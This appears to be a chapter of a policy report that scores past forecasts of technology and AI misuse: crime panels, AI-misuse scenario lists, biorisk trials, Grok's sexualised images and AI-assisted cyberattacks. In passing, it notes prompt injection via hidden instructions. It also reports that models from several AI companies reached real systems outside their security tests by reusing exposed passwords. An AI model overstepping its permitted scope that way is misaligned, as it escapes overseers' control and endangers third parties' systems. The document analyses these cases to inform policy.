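Action stopped 8 of the 30 harms, or 27%, and it worked in 8 of the 10 cases where anybody tried it. Observers who study only the other 22 harms will find 22 correct forecasts but just two attempts at prevention, both of which failed, and may conclude that warnings are useless.

The 78 warnings that no harm followed are also hard to interpret, since only 8 of them were real. Suppose officials acted on those 8 and on 20 of the false alarms. They could claim 28 successes when they had 8, because nothing bad happened in any of the 28 cases. Their critics could call all 28 a waste of money. Betts noticed this problem with warnings of military attack.

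The example also leaves out harms that nobody forecast. If there were 15 of those, forecasters would have missed a third of the 45 real dangers, and nobody could discover this from the list of warnings.

A partial solution is to check every item on a list published in advance. Three such lists are old enough for this, although it is debatable whether some of their forecasts came true.

### The British crime panel of 2000

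The British government's Foresight Crime Prevention Panel, which Ekblom described as looking some 20 years ahead, began work in April 1999 (Hansard, 2002). In its report *Turning the Corner*, the panel (2000) made five broad predictions that can now be compared with the record for England and Wales.

- *Electronic crime would grow.* This happened. By 2020, fraud and computer misuse accounted for more than 40% of the crimes estimated by the national crime survey.
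- *Proof of identity would become a bigger problem.* This happened too, as criminals used stolen personal details to open accounts and take out loans.
- *Property crime would fall.* This happened for traditional offences such as burglary and car theft, though online fraud replaced some of them.
- *Violence would rise.* This was wrong. The survey's estimate of violent crime fell by more than half over the 20 years.
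- *Crime would become more global.* This is too vague to judge.

Getting three out of five predictions right is respectable, but property crime had already been falling for several years when the panel made its prediction. The panel also forecast whole categories of crime, so a manufacturer could not have used its predictions to decide which product to change.

*Crime, Technology and the Future* (Davis and Pease, 2000) explained that the panel wanted to design crime out of new technology early. According to IFSEC Global's *Vision for ‘crime-proof’ products*, the panel recommended that manufacturers "crime-proof" all new products and that the country adopt a strategy for electronic crime. The Home Office minister Charles Clarke replied that the government had already created a national police unit for high-tech crime. Electronic crime grew anyway. The unit may have prevented some of it, but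 we can't observe how much there would have been without the unit.

### The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) draws on a 2017 workshop in Oxford. It covers only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and lists 19 ways people might use it to do harm.

| Scenario | Verdict by December 2026 | Reason |
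|---|---|---|
| **Digital** | | |
| Personalised phishing and impersonation | Happened | Criminals use AI to write messages and imitate people on calls |
| Automated discovery of software flaws | Happened | Attackers and defenders both use AI for this |
| More sophisticated automated hacking | Happened | AI agents now carry out much of the work in some attacks |
| Bots that imitate people to overwhelm a website | Cannot be judged | Investigators can rarely tell AI from simpler automation |
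| Automated criminal "customer service" | Happened | Extortion gangs have advertised AI negotiators |
| Choosing victims by their ability to pay | Happened differently | Criminals have used AI to set demands after stealing financial records |
| Corrupting the data from which AI systems learn | Happened differently | Attackers more often hide instructions in text that an AI system reads |
| Copying a model by questioning it | Happened differently | American developers accuse rivals of copying abilities, not the model's exact parameters |
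| **Physical** | | |
| Terrorist use of commercial drones and driverless vehicles | Happened differently | Terrorists used drones, but people piloted them |
| High-skill weapons for low-skill attackers | Not yet | Self-aiming weapons remain mostly military |
| One person launching many autonomous drones | Not yet | No criminal or terrorist is known to have done it |
| Coordinated swarms | Happened differently | Armies have used small swarms in war |
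| Autonomous attacks from a distance | Happened differently | Armies use drones that can finish an attack without a radio link |
| **Political** | | |
| Automated surveillance of dissidents | Happened | China was already doing this in 2018 |
| Fabricated video and audio of leaders | Happened | A fake video in March 2022 showed Ukraine's president surrendering |
| Disinformation tailored to individual voters | Cannot be judged | Campaigns use AI, but its effect on votes is unclear |
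| Finding and manipulating influential people | Happened differently | Known operations have used AI mostly to write posts |
| Flooding channels with false information | Cannot be judged | Much of the flood is commercial spam |
| Manipulating what platforms show people | Cannot be judged | Outsiders cannot see how platforms rank content |

Six scenarios happened roughly as described, seven happened differently, two have not happened yet and four cannot be judged. By February 2023, when the five years ended, only the surveillance and the fabricated video had clearly happened. Most of the digital misuse followed the spread of powerful chatbots, which became popular only at the end of 2022. Anyone who scored the report in February 2023 would have thought it alarmist, but would have been wrong about phishing and hacking.

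The digital forecasts were the most accurate, probably because anyone can copy software cheaply, while a physical attack still requires equipment and skill. Brundage and colleagues had noted that much of robotics was advancing more slowly than other areas of AI. When their physical scenarios did happen, they were usually carried out by armies, which had the money and the motive.

Even so, the report's accuracy is hard to judge. Its scenarios were "not intended to be definitive forecasts", some were already occurring in a limited form, and none had a probability attached. If a scenario never happens, its proponents can say they only called it plausible. Brundage and colleagues also described what was likely "if adequate defenses are not developed", so they could attribute a failed forecast to good defences.

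Brundage and colleagues cited one forecast with a deadline. In a survey published in 2017, 62% of respondents at a computer security conference expected somebody to use AI in an attack within 12 months. In February 2018, Brundage and colleagues still knew of no publicly documented case. They added that investigators might not be able to distinguish an AI attack from human work, so even a forecast with a deadline can be hard to score.

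### The University College London ranking

In February 2019, University College London brought together 31 people (14 from universities, 10 from the public sector and 7 from business). Looking up to 15 years ahead, they worked in small groups to rate about 20 kinds of AI-enabled crime for harm, criminal profit, how achievable they were and how hard they would be to defeat. The aim, according to UCL's *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), was to let policymakers act before new "crime harvests", in Pease's phrase.

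The organisers added each crime's scores for achievability and difficulty of defeat, then added its scores for harm and profit, and ranked the crimes by the lower of the two sums. The six crimes that ranked highest were therefore both feasible and damaging.

| Crime | Verdict by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Audio and video impersonation | Happened. In 2024 an employee in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with fake colleagues |
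| Driverless vehicles as weapons | Not yet |
| Tailored phishing | Happened |
| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | Not yet on the scale imagined, such as widespread power cuts |
| Large-scale blackmail | Happened differently. Many blackmailers fabricate images, whereas the groups mainly imagined AI searching personal data for secrets |
| AI-written fake news | Happened, though its effect on elections is disputed |

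The participants were right about impersonation, which they ranked first, but their lower rankings were less accurate. They considered art and music forgery the least worrying crime because AI was still bad at it, and AI can now imitate a singer well enough to fool listeners. They also ranked AI-assisted stalking near the bottom because it targets one person at a time. Sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated intimate images of real people, also target individuals and have harmed a great many of them, but the organisers' examples of impersonation were about fraud and public figures. The participants seem to have underestimated how harm to individuals can add up when the tool is cheap enough.

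Including the British panel's predictions, 12 of the 30 items on the three lists (40%) happened roughly as described. That rate is not the chance that the next warning will prove correct, because the two AI lists overlap, their compilers chose crimes that already looked plausible, and loosely worded items are easier to fulfil. The lists also cannot show how much misuse people prevented.

### GPT-2, a disputed false alarm

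In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent English. The company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. Three OpenAI employees had helped write the 2018 report, which recommended assessing some research for risk before publishing it.

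OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in stages and the full model in November 2019, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Critics had accused the company of seeking publicity and of denying other researchers a model they needed to study. The alarm looks false for GPT-2 itself, because its writing often wandered off the subject and a propagandist could get better work from a cheap human writer.

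The case that OpenAI's delay prevented misuse is weak, because two Brown University graduates built and released a similar model in August 2019 and no wave of misuse followed. It is more plausible that the delay gave people time to prepare, since outside researchers used those months to study how readers and detection software handled the model's text. Every kind of misuse OpenAI listed did become common a few years later, with better models.

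The forecast was right about the kind of misuse but wrong about which model would make it practical. That is a serious mistake for a company deciding whether to release a particular model, because each false alarm makes the next warning less credible. But the delay lasted only nine months and had fairly minor downsides. It was also the last chance to be cautious, because OpenAI could not have recalled GPT-2 after releasing it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

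### Forecasts of AI and biological risk

Forecasts with probabilities are easier to test, at least in principle. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving.

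Twenty years without such an epidemic would barely help anyone choose between those two figures. The chance of going that long without one would be about 94% if the annual risk stayed at 0.3%, and still about 74% if it stayed at 1.5%.

However, most of the experts surveyed predicted that AI would not reach that score on the virology test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

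The median expert in the study put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a flu virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against users who try to get round the restrictions, and the law required companies that make genetic material to screen customers and orders. On these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. But these are opinions about a hypothetical world, and nobody has measured the safeguards' effect on real offenders.

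### What happened in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps untrained people do practical work, which a written test cannot show. The trial involved 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on harmless tasks that modelled parts of the process of making a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading large language models, the technology behind chatbots, without some of their usual safety filters.

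Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

While the trial was under way, another group of forecasters predicted its result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

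| | Success with the internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work and made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. But only 17 virologists took part, and the differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

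Experts expected AI to pass a difficult test later than it did and to help novices in the lab more than it did. A high score was therefore a poor sign of the danger the test was supposed to indicate, at least from novices in 2025.

Parry and colleagues later told the forecasters the result and asked them again about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, deliberate or accidental, in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and 9 raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest change seems sensible, because an epidemic could also come from trained scientists, governments or laboratory accidents, none of which the trial examined.

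### Why later models may differ

The trial's results leave open the possibility that AI was useful even in 2025. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a small disadvantage) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit).

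The models have also changed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, only 29 people with AI had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. It had previously seemed that 56 had planned the work correctly and that most of them then failed at the practical stage. The AI models had often given bad planning advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. Better advice might not bring everyone else up to 41%, because the 29 may have been unusually able. Still, lack of manual skill was evidently not the only obstacle.

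*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. It adds that people with some university training may benefit more than novices, because they ask better questions and can spot wrong answers. In September 2026, the AI developer Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos 5.1 model "could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known chemical or biological weapon, but did not think the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one (*System Card*, 2026).

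Anthropic's judgement is consistent with the trial, which tested older models on people with less training, but it means the trial is out of date as a guide to current risk. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected after their first mistake.

Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, according to one of its organisers, writing for the AI evaluator METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Evidence that takes that long to gather will usually describe models that developers have already replaced.

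### What a warning is worth

Decision-makers have to respond to a warning before anyone knows whether it is real. A safeguard can be worth its cost even when harm is unlikely, so a high rate of false alarms is not in itself a reason to do nothing. In the earlier worked example, the safeguard cost 3 million and prevented 30 million of harm if the warning was real.

Suppose the decision-maker faces 100 such warnings and could also pay 0.5 million to test each one before deciding. Assume the test never mistakes a false alarm for a real danger, though it may miss some real dangers.

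| Policy | Net benefit if 30 warnings are real | Net benefit if 5 are real |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore all 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a safeguard in all 100 cases | 600 million | −150 million |
| Test first, with a perfect test | 760 million | 85 million |
| Test first, with a test that misses half the real dangers | 355 million | 17.5 million |

If 30 of the 100 warnings are real, acting on all of them is worthwhile despite the 70 false alarms. If only 5 are real, acting on all of them wastes money, and even the poor test is better than ignoring them. But when real dangers are common, the poor test is worse than no test, because it leads the decision-maker to dismiss half of them. A trial with a 36% chance of detecting a doubled risk is this kind of test if officials treat "no significant difference" as proof of safety.

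Nobody knows whether warnings about AI misuse are more like the 30% case or the 5% case, and the published lists can't settle it. This uncertainty is a reason to prefer steps that are cheap and easy to reverse. The METR article argues that AI companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and decide in advance which results would trigger their use. Having a tested safeguard ready saves a company months if a warning proves correct, with little lost if it doesn't.

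Waiting for better evidence is also much safer for some products than for others. METR's proposal to run large trials about twice a year assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release. That is possible with a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers. With an open-weight model, a warning is most useful before release, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, even if a later trial is conclusive.

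## Forecasts of AI misuse and what followed

Two kinds of AI misuse have now harmed enough people to have histories like those of drones and encrypted phones. One is making sexual images of real people without their consent. The other is hacking with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

### The early warnings about sexual deepfakes

In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Samantha Cole reported on the videos for the website Motherboard that December and pointed out that an amateur could use the same method to harass someone he knew. In June 2019 Motherboard reported on DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its anonymous creator withdrew it within days, saying people were too likely to misuse it, but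 copies kept circulating. That autumn the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornography made without consent.

These warnings identified the product, the act and the likely victims, and they described harm that had already begun. Legislators also had a remedy available, because many American states already punished people who shared private sexual photographs. In 2019 Virginia extended its law to fakes and California let victims sue, but most other states took years to follow.

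Politicians worried mostly about threats to elections and national security, which were the focus of the US House intelligence committee's hearing on deepfakes in June 2019. The law professor Danielle Citron did describe a fake sex video that harassers had made of an Indian journalist when she testified at the hearing. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report, included fabricated videos of leaders among its 19 scenarios, but no sexual images.

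### Nudification becomes a business

The images became much easier to make after Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion as an open-weight model in August 2022 and other people retrained it to produce pornography. Websites began to offer "nudification", which uses AI to make clothed people in photographs appear naked. The research company Graphika found that 34 such services attracted more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. That autumn, boys in New Jersey and Texas used AI to make fake nudes of girls at their schools.

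The operators of these services had no motive to prevent misuse because, like Phantom Secure, they were selling it. Companies with other customers did try to prevent it. When OpenAI launched its hosted image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, it blocked sexual content and did not let users upload photographs of real faces, though it allowed such uploads within months. These safeguards were imperfect and inconvenienced some lawful users, but they show that a hosted service could already refuse most requests of this kind.

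Congress passed its first major law on the subject, the Take It Down Act, in 2025. The act, which President Trump signed on 19 May, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI fakes. Sites that host users' posts must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, but they had a year to prepare. Civil liberties groups objected that companies would delete lawful material to be safe.

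Industry opposition does not explain why the law took so long. Meta and Google supported the bill, and the House passed it 409 to 2. The problem had mostly lacked a sponsor until 2024, when Senator Ted Cruz introduced the bill after hearing from one of the Texas schoolgirls. He was the kind of political entrepreneur that Wilson's theory requires. The act dealt with publishing and removing images but put no duty on the companies whose tools made them.

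### Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in August 2025 also owned the social network X. That month, after xAI added a "spicy" setting for sexual content, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked American regulators to investigate. They were concerned that people would use the setting to make sexual images of others without consent.

Four months later, X users began asking Grok's account to undress women and children in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. In the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They also described a separate estimate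 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | A random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January |
| People counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Share judged sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | About 3 million, including 23,000 images of children |

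The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether the images were sexual, and people then checked a selection. The CCDH defined sexualized images broadly enough to include anyone in underwear or swimwear. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, the CCDH did not assess whether the people shown had consented. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves, so neither total is a count of victims.

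The figure for children comes from 101 images in the CCDH's sample. Sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000, and classification errors could widen that range. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the evidence, because 23,000 is a central estimate, not a minimum, and the CCDH's category may be broader than the legal one.

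Even if only a tenth of the images in the lower estimate were made without consent, that would be 180,000 nonconsensual images in nine days. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The two figures are not equivalent because a video takes more work than an edited photograph, but Grok had removed most of that work.

X at first put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face consequences. On 8 January it limited image creation on X to paying customers, which greatly reduced the number of images. The following week it blocked requests to Grok's public account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. These limits did not cover Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people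 even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

One company had made the model, ran the service and owned the network on which the images spread. It could change Grok without anyone's permission, and did so within about two weeks once it came under pressure. It had the authority and the means to act before the scandal, and the knowledge by August 2025 at the latest, but it lacked a sufficient motive. On 6 January, X's head of product said that the network had just recorded the highest engagement in its history, though he did not mention the images.

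Regulators moved much more slowly. Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). It opened its case in January and was still deciding in October whether X had broken the law. Parliament had made it a crime in 2025 to create such images of adults, but the government didn't bring the offence into force until February 2026. Publicity and the threat of being blocked probably did more to change X's behaviour in January than any penalty a regulator had imposed.

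### The European ban

The European Union's ban on nudification tools began to apply on 2 December 2026, eleven months after the scandal. This was fast for European legislation, partly because the European Parliament could add the ban to a pending bill meant to simplify the EU's AI Act. Kingdon's theory predicts this kind of timing, but the theory of focusing events also has to explain why DeepNude in 2019 and the school cases of 2023 did not lead to a ban.

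Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions under which a company may not offer a system. The ban applies if the system's purpose is to make intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also applies to a general-purpose system if two conditions are met:

- Such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that does not require significant technical modification.
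- The system lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent them, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The European ban gives misuse forecasts a legal role they lacked in the earlier histories. The victims suing Apple over AirTags had to persuade a judge that the company owed them a duty of care. Under the ban, the duty already exists, and a public forecast makes it hard for a company to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

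The ban may still miss many of the images that caused the scandal. For adults, it covers depictions of intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, but exempts edits that do not increase the exposure of intimate parts. Many Grok users had asked for images of women in bikinis. Regulators could interpret "intimate parts" broadly, but the guidelines were still in draft when the ban took effect, and a consultation was open until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

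The penalties are also better suited to large companies than to the typical nudification site. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies it is whichever is lower. A site with a turnover of €1 million would face at most €70,000, and the authorities might not be able to find its operator. The AI Act does not cover people who make the images for personal use, so they have to be dealt with under criminal law. A separate directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and publishing such images.

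Michael McNamara, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the ban, said that legislators were "stopping it at source" (Kitson 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The older European rules mostly applied after the harm was done. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues 2026), a study of members of the European Parliament, criticizes those rules for relying on victims to find and report images, and for putting the strictest duties on the largest platforms when most of the images are on small sites, often outside the EU.

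In September 2026 Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members. They found 50 members who were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women members. The association was often indirect. Only eight members had a manipulated image still online. For 22 members, the search found pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside the politician's portrait or biography. Many of the other results were old search listings, and in some of those cases an image may never have existed. The one-in-six figure therefore reflects how many women were linked to the deepfake trade more than how many appeared in fake images.

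Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed new rules or better enforcement of those it had. The case for better enforcement is strong for X, because the Digital Services Act already required very large platforms to assess and reduce risks of this kind. But under the old rules, regulators had little to enforce against a small offshore site built to make fake nude images of people until a victim complained.

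### Why a preventable harm took so long to bar

About nine years passed between the first warnings and a European ban on the tools. Several groups could have acted sooner, but each lacked something different.

| Who could act | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Operators of nudification services | Any motive, since misuse was their business |
| General image services such as Grok | A motive, where the company expected to gain from sexual content |
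| Developers of open-weight image models | A way to change copies after release |
| Social networks, search engines and app stores | A specific legal duty, in most countries |
| Police | Authority where making the image was not a crime, and often the offender's identity |
| Victims | Knowledge that the image existed |

Some caution about restrictions was reasonable, because adults may lawfully make sexual images of themselves, artists and satirists alter photographs of real people, and software cannot detect whether somebody has consented. But a hosted service doesn't need to judge consent if it refuses to undress any real person, and few lawful users would lose much under that rule. The case for inaction is therefore much weaker here than for police access to encrypted messages, where the safeguard itself would have put everyone in serious danger.

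The balance is less clear for open-weight models. A developer can leave sexual images out of the training data, but others can train the released model on them, as they did with Stable Diffusion. Shultz and colleagues want the European rules to cover misuse of these models, as well as duties for the app stores, payment companies and web hosts that nudification services depend on. The second proposal seems more practical, because a payment company can stop serving a business even if nobody can recall the model it uses.

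### Cyberattacks by people using AI agents

Forecasts of automated hacking date back to at least the 2018 report. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the number and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations.

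The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June 2026 that AI would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Unlike John Miller's warning about drones, this forecast had a rough date, so others could check it.

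For a while, the forecasts looked like a false alarm. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Experts had still seen no such rise in early November, when the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months.

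Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The increase must have begun while officials were still waiting for it, so anyone who had scored the Five Eyes forecast at the start of November would have marked it wrong.

Reports from other countries were consistent with a rise. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times the earlier daily rate. On 5 December the FBI warned that people had been using AI in campaigns against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide since at least October. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that the American cybersecurity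 agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

Many of the warnings concerned ARTEX, a free program that uses AI models to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Its stated purpose was penetration testing, in which an organisation lets someone attack its systems to find out how secure they are. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that criminals were misusing it within weeks of its release in July. The program disappeared from its main download site on 8 October, but a search up to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, about 90% of which had first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers, but the withdrawal did not stop the program from spreading. DeepNude had also kept spreading after its creator withdrew it seven years earlier.

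### Whose action was missing?

The NCSC does not think AI has given attackers a new kind of weapon. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses in the recent attacks were "new or novel" and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI agents work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, so they find forgotten passwords and unprotected systems that a human intruder might have missed for years. They also create a lot of visible activity on a network, which helps defenders who are watching.

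On this view, the organisations that were attacked were responsible for much of the failure to act. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving long-standing weaknesses in place. During AI companies' own security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the test, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Those incidents were accidents, not misuse, but they support this view because they show that an intruder needed little ingenuity.

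Neglecting security could still make financial sense for each organisation. Suppose, with invented figures, that basic security work costs a firm 100,000 a year and would prevent 80% of the 2 million loss from a serious attack. The work pays for itself if the annual chance of such an attack is above 100,000 / (0.8 × 2 million), or 6.25%. At 3%, the firm saves money on average by doing nothing. If AI agents raise the chance to 12%, the work is worth nearly twice its cost.

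But if half the loss falls on customers whose data the attackers steal, the firm's own threshold for acting doubles to 12.5%, and it still does nothing at 12%, even if it believes the forecast completely. The same problem of external costs affects makers of trackers and drones, but here the careless party is a user of ordinary software and is itself one of the victims.

There are also reasons for caution about the NCSC's view. The agency's job is to persuade organisations to follow good practice, and its claim that good practice would have worked does not account for the burden on a small hospital or a town council. Installing hundreds of fixes quickly takes skilled staff and can itself cause failures. AI developers and the people who released the attack programs also contributed by making exploitation easier, even if organisations had left flaws unfixed.

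The attacks may not stay familiar either. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) describes a test in which two AI models broke into the hardest simulated network the UK's AI Security Institute had built, even though the institute had not planted a flaw in it. On 1 December the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet. That statement concerned what the best models can do, so it is compatible with the NCSC's statement a week earlier, which described what attackers had done and should not be treated as a forecast.

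### What incident records leave out

Nobody has a reliable count of either kind of misuse. Many victims of sexual deepfakes never learn that an image exists, and others do not report it because they are embarrassed or expect no help. The Grok images were unusually easy to count because Grok posted them in public. After X restricted the public account, fewer images appeared in public, but researchers could not see how many people had moved to the private app. A fall in a public count can therefore overstate the effect of a safeguard, just as a fall in thefts of one car model can when thieves switch to other models.

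Companies have reasons to hide a breach, and some never discover it. In its warning of 5 December, the FBI did not identify victims or give the number of incidents. Japan's figures are more useful because they come from one regulator and cover both spring and autumn, but they count reports rather than attacks. A single attack on a shared supplier can produce many reports, and publicity can prompt organisations to report incidents they would previously have ignored.

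It is harder still to tell whether an attack depended on AI, because an investigator who finds traces of an AI program may not know whether the same person would have broken in by hand. Many of the Japanese breaches are thought to involve AI, but a rise in reports could be due to AI, a newly discovered flaw in popular software, or both. The record is also biased because current AI agents are noisy. Investigators will recognise clumsy automated attacks but may attribute careful ones to people.

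Measuring attackers' speed and persistence would provide better evidence, since AI is supposed to improve both. Investigators could record how long attackers take to exploit a weakness after it is published, and how many organisations each group attacks in a month. If both measures changed sharply in several countries when a capable model or program came out, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation. Together, the reports so far make a real increase in AI-assisted attacks very probable, but they do not show how much harm AI has added.

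### Changing a model after its release

Makers of the older products had varying amounts of control over what they had sold. AI models cover nearly the whole range.

| Product | Can the maker change copies in use? | Can the maker see misuse? | Can the maker withdraw the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer drone | Often, if the owner installs an update | Rarely | No |
| Location tracker | Largely, through updates and the network that locates it | Sometimes, after a complaint | It could stop locating the tag |
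| Dedicated encrypted phone | Yes | The seller may prefer not to know | Yes, by closing the network |
| Hosted AI model | Yes, for every user at once | Often, by monitoring requests | Yes |
| Open-weight AI model | No | No | No |

A hosted model is in some ways easier to control than any of the earlier products. DJI had to get geofencing onto drones that people already owned, and Hyundai and Kia depended on owners to bring in their cars. xAI could change Grok's behaviour on X for all users in a day. This weakens the usual case for waiting until misuse is proven, since a company can add a safeguard early and relax it if it isn't needed. The company also has less excuse for delay once misuse begins.

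Monitoring has limits, however. The NCSC attributes the low cost of recent attacks partly to cheap open models and "illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models without the developer's permission. A developer that sees only the reseller's account may not know who is making a request.

Developers lose control of open-weight models once they release them. In this respect the models resemble the design for a 3D-printed gun part more than a drone, because anyone can copy them without going back to the maker. But researchers can also examine these models, small companies can adapt them cheaply, and hospitals and defenders can run them without sending private data elsewhere. Banning them would take these benefits from a very large number of lawful users.

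Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was only about three months behind the best public closed models. He used general benchmark scores, so the gap could be longer or shorter for a particular kind of misuse. If it is similar for hacking, a safeguard that covers only hosted models gives defenders about three months before attackers can download something comparable. That is enough time to install urgent security fixes, but legislation can take longer. The European Union took eleven months to ban nudification tools after a worldwide scandal.

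Safeguards on hosted models are useful even when those models have only a short lead. Nudification sites and open-weight image models were available long before December 2025, yet the number of images Grok posted rose fourteenfold in nine days when a well-known service made the process easy and public. Many of those users would probably not have bothered to install a model themselves. Engine immobilisers were likewise most effective against casual thieves. Safeguards on the most convenient product can prevent a great deal of opportunistic misuse, though they will do less against a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

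AI models are also hard to legislate for because each has many uses. British officials struggled to define even a dedicated encrypted phone, which has one main function, whereas the same AI model can write a letter, edit a photograph and test a company's network. European legislators avoided defining the product by prohibiting a particular result unless the system has adequate safeguards. This works for sexual images because a service can usually recognise a request to undress a real person, and hardly anyone has a good reason to make such a request without that person's consent.

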